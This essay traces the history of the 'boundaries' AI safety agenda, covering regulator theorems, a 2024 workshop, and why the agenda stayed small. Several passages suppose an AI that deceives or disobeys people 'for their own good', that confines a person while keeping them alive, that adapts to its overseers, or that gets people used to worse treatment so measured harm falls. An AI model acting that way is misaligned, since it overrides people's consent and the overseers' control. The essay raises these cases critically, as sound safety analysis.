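A thermostat gives a small example. The room warms by one degree at each step while the heater is on and cools by one degree while it is off. The heater switches off when the room reaches 21 degrees and on when it reaches 19. Starting at 20 degrees with the heater on, the pair goes through four states and then repeats:

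$$(20,\text{on})\to(21,\text{off})\to(20,\text{off})\to(19,\text{on})\to(20,\text{on})$$

These four states form a forward-closed set. The set excludes 21 degrees with the heater on, since the room would warm to 22. To keep the room within the range, the heater has to be in a state that suits the room's temperature. An observer who sees that the heater is on therefore knows the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. The heater's state carries some information about the room, half a bit if the observer looks at a random moment in the cycle. This is a sense in which something as simple as a heater can act as a model.

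Virgo's notation separates the agent from the environment but doesn't limit how they affect each other. Critch's definition would add such limits. Participants could therefore use the notation to discuss what an agent keeps steady before anyone had specified its boundary.

### Requisite variety

On Friday one group tried to generalise a related result of Ashby's, the law of requisite variety, and Biehl wrote up the outcome. The law gives the number of different responses a regulator needs. For example, suppose a current carries a boat off course by a whole number of metres from 0 to 7, and the rudder can correct by either 0 or 4 metres. If the pilot uses 0 for the four smaller drifts and 4 for the four larger ones, the boat still ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres off course. Two settings cannot reduce the number of possible results below four, and the pilot would need eight settings to be exactly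 on course every time.

Measured in bits, eight drifts are 3 bits of variety and two settings are 1 bit, so at least 2 bits remain:

$$\text{variety of results}\;\ge\;\text{variety of disturbances}-\text{variety of responses}$$

The formula holds when any one response gives a different result for each disturbance, as it does here. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) connected the law with a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much error a correction channel of limited capacity can remove.

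The law gives a reason for having a boundary. If a breakwater stops the current from carrying the boat further than 3 metres, only 2 bits of disturbance are left. A rudder that corrects by 0 or 2 metres then leaves 1 bit, since the boat ends up either on course or 1 metre off. A wall or a skin can likewise protect an organism from disturbances it has no response to. But the senses are also part of the boundary. An organism that closed them would lose the information it needs to choose a response, and would cope badly with any disturbance that still got through.

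Variety alone doesn't ensure safety, since a pilot who chooses at random among eight settings does no better than one with no rudder. NECSI, the New England Complex Systems Institute, therefore describes the law as necessary but not sufficient. It also offers its own generalisation, because complexity depends on how much detail one includes. For instance, whether an army has enough variety to match its enemy depends on whether one counts soldiers or divisions. A theory of boundaries needs a further generalisation, because the pilot steers once and the boat survives either way, while an organism must respond repeatedly and a bad enough result can destroy its ability to do so.

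### Membranes and viability regimes

One insight Miyazono took from the workshop was that people had been using "boundary" for two different things. Some boundaries are physical and separate an agent's body from its environment, though they don't have to be made of matter. He thought "membranes" might be a good name for these. Others are ranges of conditions that separate the states in which an agent does well from those in which it does badly. He suggested calling these "margins" or "viability regimes".

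A person's skin is a membrane in this sense because it separates one part of the world from another. The body temperatures a person can survive form a viability regime, as do the survivable amounts of water, sugar and oxygen in the blood. These ranges separate some possible conditions of the same person from others. In the thermostat example, the walls of the house are the membrane, and the forward-closed set of four states is closer to a viability regime.

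The distinction explains much of the trouble Lakin had when he tried to define safety using membranes. A starving person has intact skin but is leaving their viability regime. During an operation, the surgeon cuts the skin open while the anaesthetist keeps the patient's heartbeat and breathing within safe limits.

Protecting a viability regime seems closer to what people mean by keeping someone alive. However, someone has to say where the regime ends, and Critch had turned to boundaries because he hoped that different observers could find the same ones. *Intrinsic Viability in the Game of Life*, a project that began in spring 2024, describes how viability research is usually done. An observer sets fixed bounds on a system's states and watches whether the system stays inside them, so the observer decides what counts as dying. The project aimed to derive the bounds from the individual itself.

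Beer and colleagues did this for a glider. They described it as a closed network of interdependent processes and used that network to work out the conditions under which the glider persists. Their result shows that viability need not always be a matter of opinion. But a glider has five live cells and completely known rules, and nobody can write down such a network for a human. A person can also be kept well within the limits of survival and still be miserable, and Miyazono's informal contrast between an agent's "happy" and "sad" states sets a higher standard than staying alive.

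### What is a system?

On Friday afternoon, a small group listed every important word and symbol from Virgo's talk and found that none had an agreed meaning, including $h: E\times A\to E\times A$. Sophie Libkind, a mathematician who attended the workshop with many of her colleagues, described the exercise in *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* on the Topos Institute's blog.

Virgo thought of $E$ and $A$ as sets, $E\times A$ as the set of all pairs, and $h$ as an ordinary function. One listener was translating this into polynomial functors, which describe a system by the outputs it can show and the inputs it can accept with each output. Another was thinking of something more general than subsets of states. Each translated silently, and Libkind wrote that every conversation was "secretly a heated negotiation about ontology", that is, about what the words meant.

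The thermostat shows how such differences could matter, since two people could accept the same sentence and disagree about what follows from it. One such sentence is "the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees". If the heater always follows its rule, this means that every next state is in the range. If the heater fails at random once in a thousand steps, it could mean that the room stays in the range with high probability, or that it never leaves, which is false. In a possibilistic model, it could mean that all the possible next states are in the range, or only that one of them is. If time is continuous, there is no next state, so the claim has to be defined another way.

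Libkind thought that arguing about definitions was much of the work of doing mathematics about things one cares about. But at a workshop on boundaries she wanted to argue about "boundary" and "boundary violation", and the participants were stuck on prerequisites such as "system" and "dynamics". She recommended that the organisers of any future workshop define the basic words beforehand.

Her group proposed a set of meanings taken from double categorical systems theory, a framework by David Jaz Myers. In *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, Capucci (2025) describes the framework as distilling several earlier ways of applying category theory to systems. The thermostat helps explain the main terms in words.

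| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The kind of connections something has to the outside | A temperature reading comes in and an on/off signal goes out |
| System | An interface together with something that has it | A thermostat made from a strip of metal, or one run by a computer |
| Interaction | A pattern for connecting several interfaces, which also fixes the interface of the whole | The wiring between thermostat, heater and room |
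| Systems interacting | The larger system that results when actual systems are connected in this pattern | The heated room |

In symbols, if $\varphi$ is the interaction and $S_1,\dots,S_n$ are the systems, the larger system is

$$\mathsf{Sys}(\varphi)(S_1,\dots,S_n)$$

The result is also a system with an interface, so it can be part of a larger system, as the heated room is part of a building. The definitions don't specify whether time is continuous or whether chance plays a role. One can choose that later, and statements that depend only on how the systems are connected hold either way.

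The proposal did not yet cover everything in Virgo's talk. Libkind listed four ideas that still needed definitions: the space of a system's possible states, forward-closed sets within that space, time, and what it means to be part of a system. One of Lakin's questions in November had also been about time.

An interface in this sense also differs from a boundary in Critch's sense. Systems affect each other only through the connections that the interaction specifies, so nothing can leak past an interface. This makes perfect boundaries easy to describe, but not leaky ones. The space of states on Libkind's list may help with leaky boundaries, since she wanted it partly to study ways of dividing a system that its dynamics do not respect, and a leaky boundary is such a division.

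She did not expect the choice to be permanent, but thought people should change it only with a proof that they had to, "or at least slightly more than just a vibe". She also named alternatives, including polynomial functors and a more concrete version based on wiring diagrams. The framework was still developing. Topos Institute's *A Retrospective on the Oxford–Topos Meeting* (2024) records that the institute's researchers had met colleagues from Oxford a month earlier to work on open problems in the category theory of systems.

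The drawback of settling on this vocabulary was that, though natural to participants from applied category theory, it would have been new to many of the others. Miyazono roughly estimated that 40 per cent of the participants usually went to conferences on applied category theory, another 40 per cent to conferences on artificial life, and the rest to interdisciplinary events.

### Write-ups and plans

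The participants spent most of Saturday writing. Besides Libkind's post and Biehl's piece on requisite variety, the workshop produced at least one other write-up by Biehl and a post on nondeterminism, which came out of a small discussion group that day. Virgo and Biehl discussed some of the issues from the workshop in a panel at a later workshop in Kyoto.

Miyazono, Baltieri and Fong discussed organising a continuation, possibly next to a conference, though the split between fields made it hard to choose one. Miyazono also suggested a more concrete problem, connected with Dalrymple's programme at ARIA. If that programme produced a shared library of scientific models, different groups might keep separate collections, each with its own way of dividing up the world. He wanted a way to specify a boundary violation in one collection and reliably identify the same violation in another. For example,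 if one model described a patient as a set of chemical concentrations and another as a set of organs, the method would have to identify a poisoning as a violation in both.

This is close to what Dalrymple had asked for in 2022, a safety property that still holds when an AI's way of describing the world changes. It is also easier to test than the five questions from November, because researchers can check whether two models of the same patient flag the same poisonings. Miyazono warned that work on it could move far from Critch's four-part division of the world.

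## May 2024 to 2026: the mathematics that followed

Three participants in the Berkeley workshop, Virgo, Biehl and Baltieri, later proved a theorem about regulators, the subject of Virgo's talk there. They published it in August 2025 with Matteo Capucci, who works on the category theory of systems. The theorem, like the talk, involves an agent and an environment whose joint state never leaves a certain set. But Virgo and colleagues mention neither the workshop nor Critch. They trace their approach to a 2021 paper on when an observer can interpret a physical system as reasoning about the world, and write that the new work came partly from trying to remove technical assumptions from a 2019 paper by Friston. The workshop participants therefore seem to have discussed a project that was already under way, which is only a weak reason to credit the boundaries agenda with the result.

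### How a regulator comes to have beliefs

Conant and Ashby's 1970 proof that a good regulator must be a model covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as the mathematician John Baez and John Wentworth had both pointed out in blog posts. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to a caretaker who keeps a house dry by closing either the shutters or the windows, whichever he feels like, because his responses aren't a fixed function of the weather.

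Virgo and colleagues start with an agent that has a set $X$ of internal states. A rule $r$ gives its action in each state, and a rule $u$ gives its next state from the present one and a sensor reading. The environment has a set $Y$ of states and a rule $e$, which takes the present state and the agent's action and returns the next state and the reading. At each step the agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent takes in the reading $s$:

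$$(y',s)=e(y,r(x)),\qquad x'=u(x,s)$$

An observer also chooses a "good set" $G$, the pairs of agent and environment states that count as success. $G$ can concern the environment, such as the temperature of a room, or the agent, such as the temperature of its body. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ that is forward-closed, meaning that a system that starts in $R$ stays in $R$. The definition doesn't require success from every starting point.

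The thermostat from the previous section, which switches at 19 and 21 degrees, fits this description. The agent is the heater, which has two states, and its sensor distinguishes only "19 or below", "in between" and "21 or above". If success means keeping the room between 19 and 21 degrees, $R$ is the cycle of four states that the heater and room pass through.

The new idea is to interpret $R$ as a set of beliefs. For each internal state $x$, the observer lists the environment states that occur with it in $R$:

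$$\psi(x)=\{y : (x,y)\in R\}$$

The list is 19 and 20 degrees when the heater is on, and 20 and 21 when it is off. The observer treats each list as what the heater "believes" about the room. These beliefs are sets of possible temperatures without probabilities, and they must change rationally. The table shows how they change over one step.

| Heater now | Belief now | Reading | What follows from it | Heater next | New belief |
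|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 | 21 or above | 21 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| On | 19 or 20 | In between | 20 | On | 19 or 20 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | 19 or below | 19 | On | 19 or 20 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | In between | 20 | Off | 20 or 21 |

In the second row, someone who knew the old belief, the action and the reading could work out that the room is at exactly 20 degrees. The new belief is vaguer, because a heater with two states can't keep track of more. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting. A new belief may include more possibilities than the evidence leaves open, but it may not exclude any of them:

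$$\mathrm{update}(\psi(x),r(x),s)\subseteq\psi(u(x,s))$$

Here "update" means the set of environment states that remain possible after the action and the reading.

The main lemma is that $R$ is forward-closed exactly when the beliefs obtained from it satisfy this condition. The proof is short. Forward-closed means that whenever $(x,y)$ is in $R$, so is the next pair $(x',y')$. By the definition of $\psi$, this means that whenever $y$ is among the possibilities for $x$, $y'$ is among the possibilities for $x'$. Grouping the $y$ that would produce the same reading turns this into the condition on updating.

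The good set $G$ likewise gives, for each $x$, a list $\phi(x)$ of the environment states in which the agent succeeds. $R$ lies inside $G$ exactly when every belief $\psi(x)$ lies inside $\phi(x)$. This gives the theorem that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently, aren't all empty, and always imply that its goal is met.

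The condition fails if, for example, the observer adds the pair "21 degrees, heater on" to $R$. The belief for "on" is then 19, 20 or 21. After a step of heating, a reading of "21 or above" leaves 21 and 22 as possibilities, but the belief for "off" contains only 20 and 21. The beliefs become incorrect because the room can now leave the set.

The new theorem doesn't require the regulator to be the simplest one, so the caretaker with two good responses is no longer a problem if his whims are part of his internal state. The artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model are not a problem either, because the model may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so its "belief" that the world is somewhere in $R$ never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs would change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice that Conant and Ashby drew from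 their own theorem, that a designer should always begin by building a model.

Because the theorem is so general, it provides little information on its own about any particular agent. Most of the proof translates one set of definitions into another, and the interesting question of how closely an agent's states are intertwined with its surroundings remains open.

### The observer who draws the line

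To apply the theorem, an observer has to decide which system is the agent, where its boundary lies, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. Virgo and colleagues doubt that any of these is a property of the system alone. Critch had hoped for nearly the opposite, that observers with different interests would find the same boundaries by measuring information.

Observers who agree on the boundary and the goal can still disagree about the beliefs. If the goal is to keep the room between 18 and 22 degrees, the four-state cycle is still a regulating set, and under it a heater that is on "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. But this goal also allows a larger regulating set, under which a heater that is on "believes" the room is anywhere from 18 to 21 degrees. The heater and the room behave identically in both cases.

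Virgo and colleagues suggest reducing the observer's role by studying every possible division into agent and environment at once, by scoring the divisions numerically, or by borrowing from biology and letting the good set be all the states in which the system still exists. They leave the last idea as a suggestion, but cite Beer and colleagues' 2024 derivation of a glider's conditions for survival. The idea is close to what Miyazono called a viability regime. If it worked for people, it would supply part of a definition of staying alive.

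The theorem includes no measure of how well a boundary holds. Critch's boundaries separate things only approximately, but in the theorem the separation is exact, because the environment affects the agent only through the sensor and the agent affects the environment only through its actions. A virus that entered the agent some other way would have to count as a sensor reading.

The time-step problem in Critch's October 2022 definition also arises here, in a system built for another purpose. If one records only the heater and the room temperature at each step, the temperature determines whether the heater will switch, and infiltration is one bit. If one also records the sensor reading as a separate half-step, infiltration is zero.

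Protecting someone also takes more than regulation, since an AI could perfectly regulate a person's survival while keeping that person in a locked room. The environment's rule does not distinguish a cold night from a burglar, or crossing a boundary with consent from crossing it without consent.

### The internal model principle

A companion paper by the same four people, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, March 2025), separated out the assumptions behind one version of the internal model principle. The principle is a family of results that control theorists have developed since the 1970s. Roughly, a controller that cancels out a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them.

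Their setting has an environment, a controller and a "plant", the engineers' word for what the controller is supposed to keep steady. The environment disturbs the plant and is itself undisturbed. The controller observes the whole state of the plant and acts on it. They also assume that, from any starting point, the system eventually reaches its target states and stays there, and that the controller then runs by itself, without needing to observe the plant.

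A floodgate on a timer satisfies these assumptions if high tide comes exactly every twelve hours. The environment is the hour of the day, from 0 to 23, and the timer has twelve positions. Once set from the water level, the timer opens and closes the gate at the right times without further readings. A "model" here is a simplified copy whose motion matches the original's. Moving the day forward by an hour and then finding the timer's position gives the same answer as finding the position first and then moving the timer forward by one position.

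Under these three assumptions, Baltieri and colleagues prove that the settled controller is a model of the whole system, including itself. They connect this with embedded agency, citing Demski and Garrabrant, whose character Emmy must also reason about a world that contains her. The traditional conclusion, that the controller models its environment, requires a fourth assumption that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. The floodgate satisfies this assumption, but Baltieri and colleagues find it hard to justify in general.

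They then prove that every model of this kind can be interpreted as a set of beliefs. When the timer is at 3, the hour is 3 or 15, and one step later it is 4 or 16. These beliefs are unusually simple because they never overlap and sensor readings do not affect them.

This result doesn't cover the thermostat, which breaks the third assumption. Whether a heater that is on stays on at the next step depends on the room, so the heater's current state alone doesn't determine its next one. Baltieri and colleagues point out that many ordinary controllers also break this assumption, because noise forces them to keep correcting. The August theorem requires neither this assumption nor a full view of the plant, so it is more useful for describing animals and people.

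The three-part setting looks a little like Critch's. The environment reaches the controller only through the plant, so the plant is a layer between them, and infiltration into the controller is zero. But this layer exists by assumption, and it is also the thing that needs protection. The environment's independence is a further problem for safety. It suits tides and weather, but it rules out anything that responds to the system, such as a burglar who examines the lock before choosing his tools or an AI that adapts to its overseers.

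Category theorists with other questions have also taken an interest in the August theorem. *Categorical systems theory* (Corfield, 2026) lists it among the starting points for an informal seminar on control and emergence, in which a whole behaves differently from what its parts would suggest. The announcement describes such papers as responses to active inference and doesn't mention safety.

### Harm as surprise

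One proposal from Friston's tradition does concern AI safety. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems learn what people care about by learning how people represent the world. "Structure learning" means working out from data which hidden things exist and what causes what. Friston is a co-author, and the paper doesn't cite Critch.

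The paper begins with a boundary almost identical to Critch's, except that it usually goes around the brain and leaves the rest of the body outside. An arm's position is then part of the external world, which the brain learns about through the senses and changes through signals to the muscles. An AI that protected only this boundary would have no reason to prevent a broken arm, because the pain would reach the brain through the senses, which the boundary permits.

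Da Costa and colleagues define harm without using the boundary. Harm to a person at a given time is

$$\mathrm{harm}=-\log P(d)$$

where $P(d)$ is the probability that the person's own model of the world assigns to what they are experiencing. If someone's model gives a normal body temperature a probability of 90 per cent and a dangerous fever one in a thousand, the first contributes about 0.1 units of harm and the second about 6.9. In active inference, an organism expects the conditions it needs, so its expectations double as its preferences.

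Critch had used an outside observer's surprise to judge whether a description of an organism still fits. This definition uses the organism's own surprise, and it handles some cases that membranes could not. Starvation counts as harm, although nothing crosses the skin, because a starving body is far from the state its model predicts. A patient who has agreed to an operation expects the incision, so it surprises them less than a stabbing would.

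The same feature creates a problem, because people also come to expect bad treatment. The paper allows preferences to be learned from experience. If a prisoner comes to expect a beating with a probability of one in two instead of one in a thousand, the measured harm from each beating falls from 6.9 to 0.7, though the blows are just as hard. Dalrymple's definition of piercing a boundary had a similar weakness, since more concrete around a prisoner made no difference. An AI could reduce the harm on either measure by getting people used to worse treatment.

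Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this with Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Their robot estimates the person's level of harm and has a preferred distribution in which serious harm is exponentially rarer than slight harm. It chooses actions that keep the predicted harm close to this distribution and help it learn how the person is doing. For example, it might ask questions before acting on a request.

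A robot like this would protect people without necessarily respecting them. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a benevolent agent might disobey a person's explicit orders for that person's own good, or deceive people for their benefit. They suggest limiting what it can do until it understands people well enough. Their proposal has no boundary protocol, which would address the problem directly by making some actions depend on consent. They present the proposal as a research plan and say that nobody is close to building such laws into anything beyond toy examples.

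They also describe alignment between parties that have no understanding of each other's minds, such as gut bacteria and their host, which mostly get along. Hyland, Gavenčiak, Da Costa and others had studied arrangements in which each member of a group does as well as it can according to its own model, and called them "free-energy equilibria". Kulveit, who had commented on Critch's first post, was a co-author.

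### An AI that wants to hurt Steve

Lakin had suggested in *agent membranes and formalizing safety* that one could largely formalise keeping an agent safe as preserving its membrane. He later funded work that argued against relying on this idea, through a regrant (money that a funder had let him distribute).

The argument changes the earlier example, in which Bob secretly hurts minds that Steve would care about, so that an AI does the hurting. The AI is completely committed to leaving Steve's membrane intact, and it never needs to look inside the membrane. If Bob knew Steve before anyone built the AI, Bob can tell it which minds to create.

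Giving every mind its own membrane would rule out this plan, but not others that a much cleverer AI might find. Training the AI to care about membranes doesn't help, because it can care about Steve's membrane and still want to hurt him. A membrane that reliably protects Steve must therefore prevent the AI from coming to want to hurt him, which requires the membrane to also cover the choice of the AI's preferences about him.

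The argument is about a powerful AI that acts on its own and takes its goals from billions of people by the same rules for each, where everyone has the same kind of membrane. One commenter on membranes had suggested that a person's membrane might extend over everything they care about. That can't work for billions of people, because two of them may want opposite things done with the same historic monument. A membrane that covers only the adoption of preferences about a person avoids this conflict, but it leaves the AI free to ruin the monument.

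Critch's mathematics can express the requirement. Suppose the AI decides by majority vote among Steve and two other people whether to adopt a certain preference about him, and each votes at random. If we count the AI's decision as part of Steve's active boundary, the other votes influence something that only Steve should control. Given Steve's own vote, the outcome matches it three times in four, so the infiltration is

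$$\tfrac14\log_2 4+\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac43\approx 0.81\text{ bits}$$

If Steve alone decides, infiltration is zero, so the requirement is coherent, but it would give him a lot of power. If Steve is violent and his neighbour Ann wants the AI to keep him away from her, that preference concerns both of them. If each can only veto such preferences, Steve can block Ann's, and if each can impose them, their choices may contradict each other. A usable version would have to distinguish wanting to hurt Steve from wanting to stop him, and the argument includes no way to do this.

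The conclusion that a membrane has to cover the AI's preferences also holds only if nothing else prevents the AI from wanting to hurt people. Developers might prevent that in training, or avoid building an AI that acts on its own. Dalrymple's plan took the second approach, and its proofs were supposed to cover every strategy a policy could use, including those nobody had thought of. Such proofs still depend on the definition of harm, so the argument applies to that definition even where it doesn't apply to the rest of the plan.

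The writer calls the requirement necessary but far from sufficient, and explains its use with the example of Gregg, a man who regards most people as heretics and thinks any AI has a duty to hurt them as much as possible. A proposal that pleases Gregg must be bad for most people, so his approval is a good reason to reject it, but his disapproval proves very little. Similarly, designers can discard a membrane that clearly ignores how the AI gets its preferences, without concluding that the others are safe.

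The example of Gregg also counts against the fallback in bargaining that Critch's first post had suggested, an agreement behind a veil of ignorance. Suppose two people like Gregg each consider the other a heretic. Both would reject an AI that punishes neither of them, the one punished would reject an AI that punishes only one, and both would reject an AI that punishes everyone. The writer concludes that they could never agree on a fallback either. Dalrymple's proposal to consider only AI actions that leave everyone at least as well off, by their own standards, as if the AI didn't exist would also fail with these two people.

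This objection works better against Dalrymple's proposal than against Critch's. If everyone has a veto, two fanatics can rule out every action. But the parties to a bargain get their fallback whether or not they approve of it. The house with a wall that A can't breach protects B even if A thinks B deserves punishment. Critch needed a hypothetical agreement only where there was no wall and no convention. Even there, the objection assumes that the two men keep their moral views while imagining they don't know who they are. If they also had to allow for being born with the other's views, each would have a reason to prefer that nobody be punished.

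## Why the agenda stayed small

New posts about boundaries almost stopped after 2024. The LessWrong tag that Lakin created under the username Chipmonk listed 51 posts on 24 August 2026, including a few older ones on related ideas.

| Year | Posts | By Lakin, alone or jointly | By Critch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| 2023 | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
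| 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026, to 24 August | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seventeen of these posts appeared in the twelve months before 3 May 2023, when Lakin called the subject booming. Only one, Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, appeared in the twelve months to August 2026, and nobody had commented on it. Chipmonk's tag on the Alignment Forum listed just 20 posts in 2025.

The tag is a rough measure. According to the page's edit history, Lakin attached it to two essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one of which, *On green*, has the most votes on the list. The tag also misses some work, such as Critch's 2026 essay on why stealing is bad and the 2025 theorems about regulators. People apply tags by hand, so part of the drop may only mean that Lakin stopped doing it.

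Lakin's fourteen posts also got far fewer votes than Critch's six, with a median of about 20 points compared to about 92. Critch was better known, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference in quality. But it suggests that Lakin's burst of writing in 2024 didn't bring in many new readers, even though his January post on safety started a long discussion.

### People and money

At the end of 2023, the boundaries agenda had about one full-time worker, Lakin, and less than $100,000 in funding from a private donor and the Foresight Institute. A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a volunteer survey of the field, put the staff at half a full-time worker. It listed no funder, and the only output it listed for the year was "Chris posts". The people it named were Lakin, Critch, Dalrymple, Miyazono and Baltieri.

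The reviewers spent only about an hour on each entry and missed the $40,000 from ACX Grants, which makes up most of the $46,000 in contributions of known size. At the $10,000 a month Lakin had budgeted for each researcher, $46,000 would have paid one person for about four and a half months, with nothing left for workshops.

Other theoretical work on agents was also small. The table gives the survey's estimates for some related projects and for one organisation that tests and studies existing AI models.

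| Project | Full-time staff | Funding announced in 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.5 | None listed |
| Formal definitions of "structure" and "agency" (Alex Altair and others) | 2 | $60,000 |
| A fully formal goal for an AI to work out (Tamsin Leake and others) | 1–10 | $55,000 |
| Hierarchical agency (Kulveit and others) | 1–10 | None listed |
| Natural abstractions (Wentworth and others) | 1–10 | None listed |
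| Formal explanations of neural networks (ARC Theory) | 1–10 | $1.7 million |
| Apollo Research | 10–50 | $4.9 million |

Including the missing $46,000, the boundaries agenda had nearly as much announced funding as the projects of Altair and Leake. The largest sums and teams were elsewhere. By the survey's estimate, more than 100 people worked on interpretability, the study of what trained models are computing, and more than 1,000 worked on the standard methods for training models to behave well. In 2024 it was normal for a theory of agents to have only a handful of researchers, so the agenda's small size needs less explanation than its failure to keep even one person.

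The survey may also have made the work harder to find. It sorted projects by the problems on Dalrymple's August 2023 list and put boundaries under only one, the worry that humans can't be full parties when superintelligent systems combine their goals. Few people work on that problem. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) counts three research agendas that could help with it and 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values. Dalrymple had wanted boundaries mainly as a way around that difficulty, but a newcomer who looked under that heading in 2024 wouldn't have found them.

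### What the main figures did instead

Boundaries research was never Critch's main job. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he wrote that it took him most of 2012 to 2021 to realise he should try to change industry through for-profit businesses. He therefore seems to have decided this before he published his first post on boundaries, in July 2022. The first post about Encultured AI followed less than two weeks later. When he summarises his career in the essay, he goes from game theory to video games to healthcare and leaves out the boundaries sequence.

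By 2024 he was spending a day to a day and a half each week on keeping AI under human control, through writing, advocacy and support for other people's work. He thought the problem had become more urgent but much less neglected since he started. He estimated a 35 per cent chance that people would lose control of one of the first very capable AI systems and die out as a result. He estimated a further 50 per cent chance that people would die out more slowly, as they gradually handed the economy over to machines, which was the risk that had led him to healthcare.

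Critch argued that technical methods for making AI obey wouldn't prevent the slower route, because some people would willingly let machines replace humanity. He guessed that 1 to 10 per cent of people would tolerate this, and that the change would make them more powerful until they died too. He hoped businesses that care for people would also lobby for policies that keep people alive.

This suggests a reason he left boundaries behind, though he didn't present it as one. The slow route resembles the abandoned economy, where everyone could die without anyone crossing a boundary. Pollution, one of the causes of death he expected, does enter people's bodies, but companies could cause much of the rest through ordinary business decisions that a measure of infiltration would miss. So by 2024 he gave more weight to a danger that his October 2022 definition handles badly than to the one it suited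 better.

Critch found a practical version of an old problem in healthcare. He called it a rich setting for getting AI to look after people while respecting their autonomy and informed consent, which is what Dalrymple's cancer patient needed from a boundary protocol. He also thought immunology was an excellent model for how humanity could combine security with distributed autonomy. The comparison is apt because an immune system has to attack viruses and tolerate food, but the essay offers no formal way to tell the two apart. Critch hoped that better AI tools would help his company define in technical terms what healthy cells, families and countries have in common.

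Dalrymple's main job was running the ARIA programme. He also had less reason to want a short formal rule as he came to trust the judgement of some AI models more.

Garrabrant attended the first workshop, but his only post about Critch's definition dates from October 2022. He was already working on finite factored sets. MIRI, where he had developed much of that theory, was also changing, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* calls it a governance organisation and so leaves its work out of scope. The change at MIRI meant less institutional support for research like his, but it doesn't establish why he wrote nothing more on boundaries.

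Miyazono had Atlas Computing to run. After the April 2024 workshop, he wasn't sure how much he would help with future ones and said he'd be happy for someone else to take over. He admitted that he had said the same before both workshops.

Most of the writing therefore fell to Lakin, who wrote or co-wrote ten of the sixteen posts tagged in 2024, including a dialogue, a workshop report and two questions to readers, one about which technical topics could help with boundaries. On 11 April he published *Boundaries Update #1*, but no second update appears under the tag. His last post under the tag, *What is autonomy? Why boundaries are necessary*, is from October 2024 and links to his personal blog rather than the newsletter he had used for the workshops. None of the titles indicates that he was stopping or why.

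The agenda seems to have stayed small more because people lacked free time than because they lacked money. The guests at Lakin's first workshop already had funding for other research. More money might have let them spend some of their time on boundaries, but it wouldn't have supplied someone whose career depended on the idea.

### Explanations from the workshops

Several participants left accounts of what held the work back. Libkind blamed the lack of agreed terms, but even she had doubts about the main term. In her post for the Topos Institute, she included both the walls of her home and the temperature setting on her thermostat as examples of boundaries, while Miyazono wanted to call the two by different names. Libkind added that she would prefer to discuss the subject in terms of "containers and integrity".

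Disagreement over definitions must have slowed the work, but work in other fields has continued despite it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reports that researchers trying to understand optimisation had the same trouble, because existing theories were either rigorous or good at capturing what people mean by the word, but not both. The review still counted between one and ten people working on that problem.

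A more specific difficulty may have been the April participants' division between applied category theory and artificial life. Miyazono raised it as an obstacle to organising another meeting, and it probably also affected what people chose to work on afterwards. Category theorists can publish papers about composing systems, and artificial-life researchers can publish papers about gliders, without using Critch's definition. No established conference or journal would have rewarded them for improving it.

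The 2025 theorem about regulators doesn't use Critch's four-part division of the world, which is the kind of divergence Miyazono had warned about. But work on the theorem was probably under way before the Berkeley workshop, so the omission doesn't show that researchers had abandoned the division.

### Unfinished posts and missing experiments

Critch left parts of his plan unfinished, and nobody else completed them. In the index to the *«Boundaries» Sequence*, he promised a final post on existential risk, written for a non-technical audience and shared on the Effective Altruism Forum. It would have been the natural place to explain to people outside the theory of agents why boundaries mattered. The list of tagged posts does not include that post, separate posts by Critch on the eight alignment problems, or a proof by anyone of the theorem he suspected about colonies of organisms.

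Many ambitious sequences end early, but others can continue them if the author leaves a clear next task. A student who read Critch's October 2022 definition would have known what infiltration meant but had no dataset for measuring it, no program to improve and no precise conjecture to prove. Encultured AI's benchmark might have provided such a task, but it seems never to have appeared.

Shard theory also began as a theory of agents, but it developed differently. It models a person or an AI as a collection of influences on behaviour, or "shards", rather than as having a single goal. By 2024 the work descended from it consisted mainly of experiments on machine-learning systems, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists more than $581,000 in announced funding for that work over two years. Its results include gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns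 from particular data to a chosen part of the network. People can use or criticise such results even if they doubt the original theory.

Boundaries would have been harder to test in this way. An experimenter can put a trained model through thousands of trials, but Critch's main examples were people, cells and countries. Someone could still have built small artificial creatures with known boundaries, trained an AI not to pierce one kind, and checked whether it left another kind alone. The result would have been useful even if the AI had clearly failed.

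The field was also moving towards nearer-term problems. The 2024 survey describes a continuing shift from alignment to control, which aims to detect and stop misbehaviour by systems that may not share our goals, and a continuing movement of people into governance. This probably made recruitment harder for every theory of agents, so it can't explain why boundaries did worse than most related agendas.

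### Rejected or renamed?

Dalrymple's ARIA thesis specified safety without boundaries, but he seems to have set the idea aside because it wasn't ready. He never declared that boundaries had failed, and in the month he published the first version of the thesis he was still hoping for progress at the workshops. The thesis is nonetheless the strongest evidence for another possible reading, that researchers examined boundaries and concluded that they weren't enough.

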